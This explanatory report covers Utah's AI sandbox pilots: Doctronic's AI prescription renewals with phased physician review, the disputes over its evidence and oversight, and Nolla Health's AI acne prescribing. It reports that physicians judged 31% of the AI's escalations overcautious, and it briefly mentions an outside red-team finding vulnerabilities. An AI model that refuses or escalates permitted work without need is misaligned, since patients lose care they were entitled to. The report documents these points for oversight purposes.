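# Utah's move from AI prescription refills to AI first prescriptions for acne

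## How can Utah let an AI prescribe at all?

Utah lets an AI prescribe through a temporary contract in which the state agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules against one particular product. Two companies, Doctronic and Nolla Health, rely on such contracts. In January 2026, Utah announced that Doctronic's AI would renew prescriptions that clinicians had already written. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorized its AI to start treatment by assessing an adult's acne and choosing a drug for it.

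### Who may prescribe

Utah allows only licensed individuals to prescribe. Recent legislation extended prescribing authority to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants, according to Doctronic's application to the state, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a signed contract despite its title. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* is therefore slightly too narrow when it summarizes state law as ordinarily requiring a doctor to issue prescriptions. The Division of Professional Licensing, which the Utah Code's *Division of Professional Licensing Act* places in the Department of Commerce, enforces the rules on who may hold a license.

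An AI system has no license and cannot get one. If a company let its software authorize prescriptions, the Division could treat that as "unlawful conduct", the Act's term for offenses such as practicing without a license. Utah's telehealth statute is another obstacle because it defines a provider as an individual. A physician who put her name on prescriptions she hadn't reviewed could face discipline for unprofessional conduct. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), which favors the Utah approach, most pharmacy laws assume that a physician personally approves every renewal, so a pharmacist who relied on an AI's authorization outside a supervised pilot might break the rules on what pharmacists may do.

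### Refills, renewals and first prescriptions

In everyday speech, "refill" can mean either a refill or a renewal. If a physician prescribes a blood pressure tablet with three refills, the pharmacist can dispense each one without a new medical decision, because the physician approved them all at the start. Once the refills run out or the prescription expires, the patient needs a renewal, which is a new authorization for the same drug from someone with prescribing authority.

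Doctronic's "refills" are renewals. Its application describes patients who ask the pharmacy for a refill without realizing that their prescription has expired, so the pharmacist has to ask the prescriber's office for a new one. Doctronic wants its AI to answer those requests in place of the prescriber. The company and the state both use "refill" loosely, but the contract's operative clause allows Doctronic to use its AI to "authorize the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription". The renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days, and the AI may not start a patient on a drug or change an existing treatment plan.

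Whoever writes a first prescription has to decide what condition the patient has and which treatment fits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs these trials, puts first prescriptions in a separate category called "care pathway pilots", in which an AI may evaluate a patient's initial condition, grade it and recommend treatment. The office acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that starting a treatment "carries higher clinical responsibility" than continuing one.

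### The regulatory mitigation agreement

That office, the Office of AI Policy for short, dates from 2024 and is part of the Department of Commerce, like the Division. Section 13-72-301 of the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) assigns it a research program, the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, commonly called the sandbox. The program exists to study AI products in use and recommend changes in the law. Until May 2026, the purposes listed in the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024) included encouraging the "development" of AI in Utah. The legislature replaced that word with "responsible deployment".

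Section 13-72-401 lets the Office grant a company a regulatory mitigation agreement, which permits the use of an AI product "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with" that use. The head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the sandbox's first agreement, with ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app that schools can offer to teenagers.

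The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* lists several kinds of relief: exemptions from rules, caps on penalties, periods (for example, 30 days) to fix a violation, and safe harbors for companies that keep to the negotiated terms. The Division promised not to pursue Doctronic for unlawful conduct when its AI authorizes renewals as the contract describes. The software must meet most of the duties of a telehealth provider, but it does not have to create and keep medical records for the patient, among other exceptions. The Division also will not act against a clinician who serves only as the named prescriber for a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient or other providers.

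Doctronic's agreement covers more law than the public descriptions from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suggest. The Office's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox* describes an agreement as adjusting how "one specific rule" applies. Doctronic's covers parts of the licensing act, parts of the telehealth statute, two administrative rules and seven further sections on unprofessional conduct. The Office's FAQ also describes the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched". Their wording is unchanged, but the Division has agreed not to enforce some of them for Doctronic's named prescribers.

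Any law or right that an agreement does not expressly waive stays in force, including privacy law, federal law and a patient's right to sue. The relief covers only the service described in the agreement, so Doctronic gets no protection for anything else it offers on its website. Each agreement must set out the limits on the product's use, the safeguards, the relief, and what the company must disclose to consumers and report to the Office. The Office has a duty to audit and can end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

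A first term can last up to 12 months. The Office may then grant up to two 12-month extensions, for a maximum of three years. Doctronic's contract predates the 2026 revision and provides for only one extension. Once the term and any extensions end, the ordinary rules apply again. Only the legislature, or the responsible agency through rulemaking, can make a permanent change.

### Getting in

An applicant must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, a plan to monitor and reduce risks, and a trial whose scale fits those risks. It must also show that the product offers potential substantial benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the identified risks, which is a low bar. In its paraphrase for the public, the Office says the likely benefits must "outweigh" the risks. The difference matters for any first trial, because a company with little evidence can meet the statute's wording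 but would struggle to meet the paraphrase.

The process has eight steps. After an informal conversation, the company submits a short proposal of 2 to 10 pages and meets the Office to discuss it. The company then submits an extended proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, covering the product's clinical scope, technical basis and rollout plan. The Office reads this before passing it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience. At a second meeting, the Office may ask for revisions. The company then provides its privacy policy, customer terms, insurance policy and a working demo, which staff can test for failures. The last two steps are negotiating the text and signing it.

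The company's extended proposal becomes an annex to the agreement, called Schedule B, and the company must operate as it describes there, so the safeguards in the proposal become obligations. However, not every safeguard has to exist when the company applies, because the Office generally accepts concrete commitments to build features later where it thinks that appropriate.

The Office now describes an additional medical review for clinical products. Independent clinicians and an advisory network of local and national clinical leaders examine the proposal. It then goes to an AI working group of the Medical Licensing Board, which licenses Utah's physicians. In response, the applicant revises its limits and its formulary (the fixed list of drugs the AI may renew or prescribe). Most applicants go through several rounds.

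According to the Office, Nolla's proposal went through this sequence. Doctronic's cannot have gone through all of it, because Doctronic signed in October 2025 and the Board didn't set up its working group until 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Call for Reviewers* (2026), which invited healthcare professionals to join a roster for judging proposals, also came after Doctronic signed. The Board objected to the Doctronic pilot in a letter, partly out of concern that the AI would authorize renewals independently. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) promised to involve the Board more in overseeing Doctronic and vetting later pilots. On paper, then, the first company to seek first prescriptions faced a stricter review than the first company to seek renewals.

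### Authorization without endorsement

Nolla's contract, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, is between that office, the Division and Nolla's parent company, Magic Health. It states that the grant of mitigation "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" by the state of Nolla's use of AI. Doctronic's contract has the same sentence, and the statute has a similar one. Nolla may make factual public statements about the agreement but may not imply that Utah endorses it. Doctronic needed written permission even to mention its agreement in publicity.

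In each agreement, Utah approved a test on stated conditions. It did not certify that the AI is safe or that it works, so a patient would be mistaken to think "state-approved" means what it does for a drug. Reporters nonetheless called the October agreements approvals, including Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, and Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. Their wording is understandable, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy itself writes in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it "has approved a new pilot program".

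### The pilots so far

- **23–24 October 2025:** the Office, the Division and Doctronic sign their agreement.
- **December 2025:** Doctronic's service goes live, as Deseret News (2026) reported.
- **6 January 2026:** Utah and Doctronic announce the pilot.
- **Between January and October 2026:** Legion Health joins with renewals of psychiatric drugs.
- **5 October 2026:** the state presents three more pilots, from Nolla, August AI and Expect Fitness.
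- **24 November 2026:** the Office posts draft legislation on clinical AI.

Legion's pilot is narrower than Doctronic's. Doctronic's formulary has nearly 200 common drugs for conditions from asthma to hypertension. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's AI may renew only maintenance psychiatric drugs such as SSRIs, a common group of antidepressants. It may not renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. The AI must transfer the patient to a human clinician if the patient shows signs of suicidality, mania or severe side effects, is pregnant, or asks for a transfer. For the first 250 requests, a physician checks each decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of cases. For the next 1,000, physicians check the decisions afterwards, and the required agreement rises to 99%.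 After that, random samples are checked monthly.

August AI's pilot also covers renewals only. Expect Fitness, like Nolla, has a care pathway pilot, but its product prescribes exercises rather than drugs. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the product as care plans for pelvic floor therapy, while *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes it as postpartum physical therapy. The company's agreement allows assessments, symptom screening and conservative exercises on a digital platform. Of the five companies, only Nolla is authorized to use an AI that starts patients on a drug.

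Some accounts date Nolla's launch to September 2026 and others to 5 October. Both could be right, because the contract's 12 months begin on a "Commencement Date", the day Nolla makes the AI available to customers and notifies the Office in writing, and no public announcement is required. On 5 October the state held a news conference, which KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) covered, and Nolla made the news public. The September date most likely refers to the signing or to a quiet opening before the publicity. Doctronic also had a gap between signing and launch, but its 12 months ran from signature, so more than a month of its term had passed before the service went live.

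That first term ran out in October 2026, and the Office has stressed that any continuation would need a new decision from it. The legislature may provide a more lasting arrangement. The draft of 24 November, written with Representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 session, sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An "assistive" system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision. A "directive" system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. Under these definitions,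 a prescribing AI would seem to move from assistive to directive once its physicians stopped checking prescriptions in advance. The draft has no bill number yet, and the Office is asking for comments.

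## How does Doctronic's AI renew a prescription, and what had its trial shown?

Doctronic's AI questions a patient about a drug that a clinician has already prescribed and checks the answers against pharmacy records and treatment guidelines. It then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or hands the case to a physician. In August 2026, seven months after Utah announced the pilot, a physician still had to approve every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. By then the trial had produced some evidence of how often physicians accept the AI's recommendations, but none about renewals that no physician checks first.

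### From account to pharmacy

Doctronic described the procedure in the proposal attached to its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The patient opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification service, which keeps anyone from using multiple accounts to get the same drug several times. She also confirms that she is in Utah and sends a selfie and a photo ID, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), and the system verifies her location (Medical Economics, 2026).

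Before the AI discusses a patient's request, Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain to the state. She must acknowledge this before she can continue.

She then has to show that a clinician has already prescribed the drug. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug, dose and name and compares the name with her identity. If it can't read the label or match the name, the process stops and she gets an email address for technical support. Otherwise, Doctronic looks her up in Surescripts, a national network for prescription records, and sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. Without that check, she could use an old bottle to renew a dose that her physician has since changed.

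The AI then asks clinical questions on eight topics listed in the proposal. It confirms the drug, the dose and how she takes it. It asks what condition the drug is for, whether it still works, and whether she has noticed side effects. It reviews her other drugs and supplements for harmful interactions. It asks about recent illnesses and whether she has had the lab tests that patients on this drug should have, and finishes with allergies and symptoms linked to the drug or the condition. Surescripts can confirm some of her answers about drugs, but the AI depends on what she tells it for most of the rest.

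If the patient's answers fit the guidelines, the renewal goes to the pharmacy the patient chose. In the first phase, a physician must approve it before it goes out. The AI must escalate a case that falls outside the guidelines, looks complicated or contains conflicting information. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees that an AI produced the renewal and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. Patients the AI turns down can get a code for a free video consultation, Axios reported; Doctronic normally charges $39 for one. A second AI model reviews every conversation for errors.

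Besides the bans on starting a drug and changing a treatment plan, the contract bars the AI from handling controlled substances. The ban on changes covers doses, so if blood pressure tablets no longer work well enough, the AI can only refer the patient to a clinician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by telehealth. The proposal leaves that number to "the accepted standard of care" for each drug.

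### How many drugs, and how many reviews?

Press reports put the formulary at 190, 191 or 192 drugs. The list attached to the contract has 192 numbered entries, some of which combine two or three drugs. The state later removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, which would explain the 191 in Fierce Healthcare's August article, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The 190 in other reports looks rounded. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) mentioned the removal of "several" drugs, but the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, lists only one removal. The newspaper may have included drugs that clinical reviewers struck out before the launch.

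The formulary includes statins, antidepressants, birth control, blood thinners and vitamin E. It is mostly a list for chronic conditions, as state officials describe it, but it also includes a cough and cold combination and the nausea drug ondansetron. Ibuprofen, naproxen, celecoxib and many other painkillers are on the list, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the pilot excludes pain management drugs. The pilot does exclude opioids, because they are controlled substances.

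Becker's also reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs. The contract has no such rule. It counts patients, across all drugs together:

- **Phase one:** physicians check every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy (prior review).
- **Phase two:** for the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every decision after the prescription has gone out (retrospective review).
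- **Phase three:** physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

The formulary has nine classes, so a per-class rule would require up to 2,250 prior reviews rather than 250. Doctronic may have described to reporters a stricter rule that it had set for itself, which would help explain why phase one lasted so long. The founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of Utahns could use the system in its first year. At that pace, the 250th patient would have arrived within about two weeks. Weak demand would explain the length of phase one equally well.

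Fierce Healthcare described phase two as a check on 10% of cases, which resembles the contract's phase three. Under the original terms, Doctronic's physicians must review every renewal for those 1,000 patients, though the Office can amend the procedure in writing.

The contract also sets no numerical thresholds for how well the AI must perform before it moves from one phase to the next. It only lists measures to track, including the agreement rate (the share of reviewed cases in which physicians accept the AI's decision). The state has said only that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two. Legion Health's later pilot does have numerical thresholds.

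### The 500 urgent care cases

Doctronic's application contained no results on renewals. Its main evidence was a study by Hayat and colleagues, who include both of the company's founders. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* compared the AI's conclusions with those of board-certified clinicians in 500 telehealth urgent care visits. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. The company found no cases in which the AI had made up clinical facts. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them.

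The AI and the clinician agreed on the diagnosis in 81% of cases and proposed compatible treatments in 99.2%. This gap is possible because different minor illnesses often call for the same care, but it also means that the 99.2% depends heavily on how generously the researchers defined a match.

In January, a spokeswoman for the Department of Commerce told Axios that the AI's "prescription recommendations" had matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases. That figure comes from a study of treatment plans for people with new, acute complaints, not of renewals. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the study was released in July 2025 and its results impressed the Department.

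Urgent care cases are only an indirect test of how well an AI can renew prescriptions. In urgent care, a clinician works out what a new problem is and how to treat it. At renewal, a clinician has already done both, and the AI has to judge whether the drug still suits the patient after months or years of taking it. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the Medical Licensing Board, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. He said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical situation has changed. An AI could match the clinicians in all 500 urgent care cases and still be poor at noticing such changes.

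The study was meant to support renewals, but it is more relevant to first prescriptions, which Doctronic's AI is not allowed to write.

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. In his view, the state was mostly accepting the company's word "on good faith". Phase one partly addresses this concern, because it collects that data while physicians still control every prescription. But the state agreed to the later phases, including the one in which only a sample of prescriptions is reviewed, before it had seen any results on renewals.

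### The results published in May

In May 2026, the Office published a data sheet on the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and first wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

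Those percentages have different bases, so they are easier to compare per 1,000 requests. The AI would recommend about 720 renewals, and the reviewing physician would hold back about 65 of these. It would escalate the other 280 or so, including 87 that the physicians thought didn't need escalating. The system therefore erred somewhat more often on the side of caution. The Office welcomed this and wrote that it was in no rush to change it.

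A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had held up, and in most cases saw no need for the extra information. Counting those cases as agreement gives the 97% that also appears in accounts of the trial. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post that found the results "very reasonable", correctly explains the figure as the share of recommended renewals in which at least one of two physicians agreed with the AI. From Fierce Healthcare's account, it seems the second physician saw only the disputed cases. This second review could only raise the rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had accepted. The 91% is therefore the better guide to how often one reviewing physician would approve the AI's renewal. Both physicians wanted more information for about 22 renewals in every 1,000 requests.

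Other features of the data limit what anyone can conclude from it:

- Fierce Healthcare called the sample small. Neither its article nor TechTarget's gives the number of cases, and without one a reader can't tell how far chance could have moved the percentages.
- The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.
- The physicians judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something, or the patient forgot to mention it, the reviewer might not have noticed either.

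The state said in its slides for the Board that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which fits with how often the second physician overruled the first. This offers some reassurance that the AI's decisions fall within the ordinary range of medical opinion, but two physicians who read the same incomplete file can agree and both be wrong. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, made the related point that agreement measures whether the system follows the protocol and can't prove that automated renewals prevent drug injuries over time.

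There is a little direct evidence on safety. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic used a published scale to rate the potential harm in each case where its AI and a physician disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, although the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Because physicians could stop any renewal during this phase, the absence of reported serious incidents is mainly evidence about the AI and its reviewers working together.

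There is even less evidence of benefit. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the pilot as a way to keep people from lapsing in their treatment, and promised to track adherence, access and cost. After three months, the Office had only anecdotes, such as those about round-the-clock service and help in several languages, and had left most measures of benefit for later phases. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", which suggests that patients find the service convenient but does not show whether they take their medicine more reliably.

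Adam Oskowitz, the other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians had found many escalations overcautious. A tuned system would approve some cases that the tested one sent to a physician, and the 91% figure might not apply to those cases.

### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, before those results came out, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter asking the state to suspend the program immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. The heads of the Office and the Division of Professional Licensing refused a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

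The Board argued that each renewal calls for a fresh medical judgment, because someone has to adjust the dose, check for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without this, patients may spend months or years on a treatment that no longer suits them. The two officials replied that the AI must ask about the same things in its interview and escalate unclear cases, and that patients must still see a physician at regular intervals. This is a fair but incomplete answer. The AI asks about most of what the Board listed, but it can't adjust a dose, and it will detect the need for an adjustment only if the patient's answers point to one.

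Members also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Smith, speaking for himself, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the message to the Board had been, "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it." The officials didn't dispute the timing. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the proposal before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They also reminded the Board that its role is advisory, and complained that it should have adopted such a letter in a public meeting. Leaving the Board out was odd, because Doctronic's proposal had promised to share its performance results with "the state medical board". Since then, the Office and the Board have set up a joint working group, and the Office has invited the Board to examine the pilot's data and help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

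The letter also suggested that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to protect patients. The officials replied that the state has no financial interest in any company and does not promote any. The claim that it does not promote companies is hard to reconcile with the January press release, which called the pilot a "groundbreaking partnership" and said Doctronic's AI lets patients "safely renew" prescriptions in minutes. The trial had barely begun at that point.

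The officials' main reason for refusing the suspension was that the program was already operating safely at the standard of care, because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. Pavelle also cited "physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). That is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't justify phase two, and the Board was mainly worried about an AI that renews prescriptions by itself.

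### Should the AI have to see the patient's health records?

Critics of the pilot had also pointed out that the AI doesn't see the patient's medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but an electronic health record from her regular clinic would also show lab results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergic reactions and physicians' notes. A patient on metformin for diabetes can say she feels fine, but whether the drug is still appropriate depends partly on her kidney function, which is in a lab report.

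In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to require access to these records. It acknowledged that they matter most in chronic disease, which Doctronic designed its service for, but argued that ordinary practice often falls short of the same standard. Physicians covering for a colleague work through queues of renewal requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never seen. A Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, based on the pharmacy's own file. The Office treated the comparison as limited, because a pharmacist or an emergency physician can at least see the patient.

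The memorandum sets out three options:

- **Option A:** the AI may renew only if Doctronic can retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepts a free telehealth appointment.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one or the other, and if the patient declines, record why.
- **Option C:** nothing changes.

The Office recommended option B. It feared that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular physician, whom the pilot might help the most. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The Office also wanted to learn from patients' reasons for declining. The concern about access is serious, but weaker than it looks, because a patient with no record could still have met option A by taking the free appointment.

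More seriously, the Office's safety argument conflicts with its own proposals. The Office reasoned that records would add little protection because the formulary already left out "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". But in the same memorandum it proposed that the AI renew three drugs that prevent blood clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel) only if current lab values were on file, and it wanted a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone. All four drugs were on the formulary. The Office also relied on a physician reviewing every renewal, which happens only during phase one.

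Those proposals for individual drugs are the most concrete result of the dispute. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several drugs on the list, and the Office responded with specific rules:

| Drug | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove from the formulary, along with any similar heart rhythm drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Questions about bleeding, warning signs of a stroke, interacting painkillers and planned procedures before every renewal, with any "yes" going to a physician; a first supply of 30 days; a physician visit at about day 90 and reviews twice a year after that |
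| Methylprednisolone, prednisone | No AI renewal of short tapering courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone | A blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at day 90 |

The state's later slides for the Board list changes to the pilot that included removing one drug, clarifying procedures for "certain drugs" and improving requirements on health records, so the proposals seem to have been adopted in some form. The state conceded a good deal to the Board by accepting that, for these drugs, an interview and a pharmacy record aren't enough for repeated renewals and a physician needs to see the patient on a schedule.

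### Independent evidence, accountability and licensing

In a letter of 25 June to the Licensing Board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, acknowledged that physicians were reviewing every renewal but objected to the plan for the AI to later renew prescriptions without that review. It argued that agreement rates alone don't establish that the AI is safe to work independently. An evaluation should also test whether the AI misses significant problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. The College urged the Board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independent, peer-reviewed evidence on these points.

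The College also raised automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. If Doctronic's physicians were prone to it, the 91% would be too high. They asked for more information in 9% of cases, so they weren't approving everything, but a comparison with physicians who hadn't seen the AI's recommendation would be much more informative. The state's answer to the demand for independent evidence is the outside evaluation it has started, which includes checking the data Doctronic reported. The company told reporters in July that it planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year.

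Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, analyzed the contract in March. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she noted that physicians would validate the AI's work only at first, and she expected the pilot to "swiftly" become one of the first large deployments of an autonomous system in medicine. The pilot moved much more slowly than she expected. TechTarget reported that she also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. In June, she said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts hadn't settled the matter, mostly because nobody had yet brought the question to them. Doctronic says it carries malpractice insurance for its AI.

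The Office's May memorandum supports her concern. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims over renewals made under the pilot. The slides list updated terms that "clarify liability" among the changes.

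Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor may be able to make significant changes to an AI system after an institution has accepted it, without the scrutiny it faced at the start. The contract offers some protection because it requires Doctronic to follow its written proposal and prohibits any drug outside the formulary. But adjusting how readily the AI approves renewals, as Oskowitz suggested, may not count as a change to the proposal. Pavelle also hopes to add drugs, including injectable ones such as the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes. Mello, one of the state's critics, is now listed in its healthcare AI advisory group.

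Bressman made a broader criticism in Health Affairs, calling for a licensing framework for AI with common standards for deciding when a system is ready to practice. He compares the present situation to American medicine in the early 20th century, before medical schools and boards had agreed on national benchmarks. Utah's system of separate contracts is open to this criticism because Doctronic's benchmarks are unspecified while Legion's are numerical. The state's slides include a model based on a physician's path among four possible long-term models for regulating medical AI. Under that model, the federal Food and Drug Administration would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division would then provide continuing enforcement.

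### Where the trial stood when Utah authorized Nolla

Doctronic was in phase one in April, when the state answered the Board. In mid-July, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that physicians were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In August, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. Pavelle described the arrangement as "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work". On 12 October, a week after Nolla's announcement, Yesil wrote that the state was still planning to reduce human oversight if safety thresholds held.

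Utah therefore very probably authorized an AI to write first prescriptions before Doctronic's AI had renewed any prescription without prior review. Doctronic may have moved to phase two between August and early October without announcing it. Even then, the state would have had at most a few weeks of retrospective reviews, and it must have negotiated much of Nolla's contract before those reviews began.

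In January, Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk situations, such as antibiotics, once renewals had proved safe. But the state never made new prescriptions depend on renewals proving safe. In its reply to the Board, it described each agreement as a separate test of one way of delivering a service. Bruce reported that Nolla's AI, like Doctronic's, is subject to staged physician review. Utah could learn from the renewal trial how to run such a pilot, which drugs need extra rules and how often physicians question an AI's recommendation. The trial had produced no results on how an AI performs once physicians stop checking its prescriptions in advance.

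## What does Nolla's AI do between the face scan and the prescription?

Nolla's AI grades an adult's acne from photographs of her face and her answers to a questionnaire. It then either picks a topical (skin-applied) drug from a preapproved set of treatments or refers her to a physician. The program's designers decided in advance which treatment goes with which findings, so the AI mostly judges whether the patient has acne, how severe it is, and whether it may treat her.

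### The company behind the app

Magic Health, Inc. and a subsidiary do business as Nolla Health. Luis Wenus, Luis Ruben Soenksen and Sean Geiger launched the company in Norway in 2024, according to BeautyMatter's *Nolla Health Skin Health Platform Backed by $4.5 Million Seed Funding* (2025). Its US headquarters are in New York, although the headline of ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) places it in Utah. When the company opened those headquarters in September 2025, it also launched an app called Acne Care in more than 40 US states. Nolla Health (2025) announced a $4.5 million funding round at the same time, led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, and said it had treated more than 50,000 patients abroad.

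Nolla Health says its existing service combines "proprietary AI technology with physician oversight". The Utah pilot uses an app called Nolla Derm. After the pilot's first stage, the AI may issue a prescription before any physician has looked at the case.

### From the questionnaire to the pharmacy

Suppose a 25-year-old in Provo has had pimples on her cheeks and chin for months. She can download Nolla Derm because she lives in Utah and is over 18. She verifies her identity, gives informed consent and fills out an intake questionnaire, according to a company blog post that ABC News quoted. The questions cover her medical history, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported that they also cover her family's.

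Unlike Doctronic's patients, Nolla's patients don't have to show an old label or pill bottle, because no clinician needs to have treated them before. ABC News and KSL also don't mention any check against outside pharmacy or medical records, so the AI seems to rely on what patients report about their allergies and the other drugs they take.

The next step is what the company calls a "quick five-angle face scan", which KSL describes as a set of photos in different lighting. The extra angles should help show pimples along the jaw that a single picture from the front would miss. Acne is also common on the chest and back, but the scan covers only the face, so the AI would have no information about acne elsewhere unless the patient reported it.

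The software maps her skin and looks for acne and excess oil. It then produces an "acne severity score", according to a Bloomberg report cited by Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Next, the AI generates a treatment plan and, in the company's words, "if appropriate, an initial prescription". That wording implies that some patients get a plan but no prescription, and such a plan might consist of advice and nonprescription products.

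Nolla says the process takes about 10–15 minutes. The first 100 patients will wait longer for their medicine, because two physicians must first approve each of their prescriptions. ABC News gives no estimate of how long approval takes. Approved prescriptions can go to a local pharmacy or, in KSL's words, "directly to patients", which most likely means home delivery of the drug.

She pays $4.99 a month. The blog post calls this a discounted rate and advertises treatment "from" $4.99, so the price could rise. Typical visits cost $150 to $300, according to a summary by the news aggregator Ground News that a user reposted on the Free Republic forum (Responsibility2nd (2026), in *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*). A year of Nolla Derm at the current price costs about $60, less than half the price of the cheapest of those visits. It isn't clear whether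 the subscription includes the drug. If it doesn't, she also has a pharmacy bill, as she would after an ordinary visit.

### Choosing from a fixed set of treatments

ASCO AI in Oncology reported that the AI can only select from preapproved treatment pathways, using the facial images and "structured clinical data", which presumably means questionnaire answers in fixed categories. The company says the AI can't write open-ended prescriptions or improvise.

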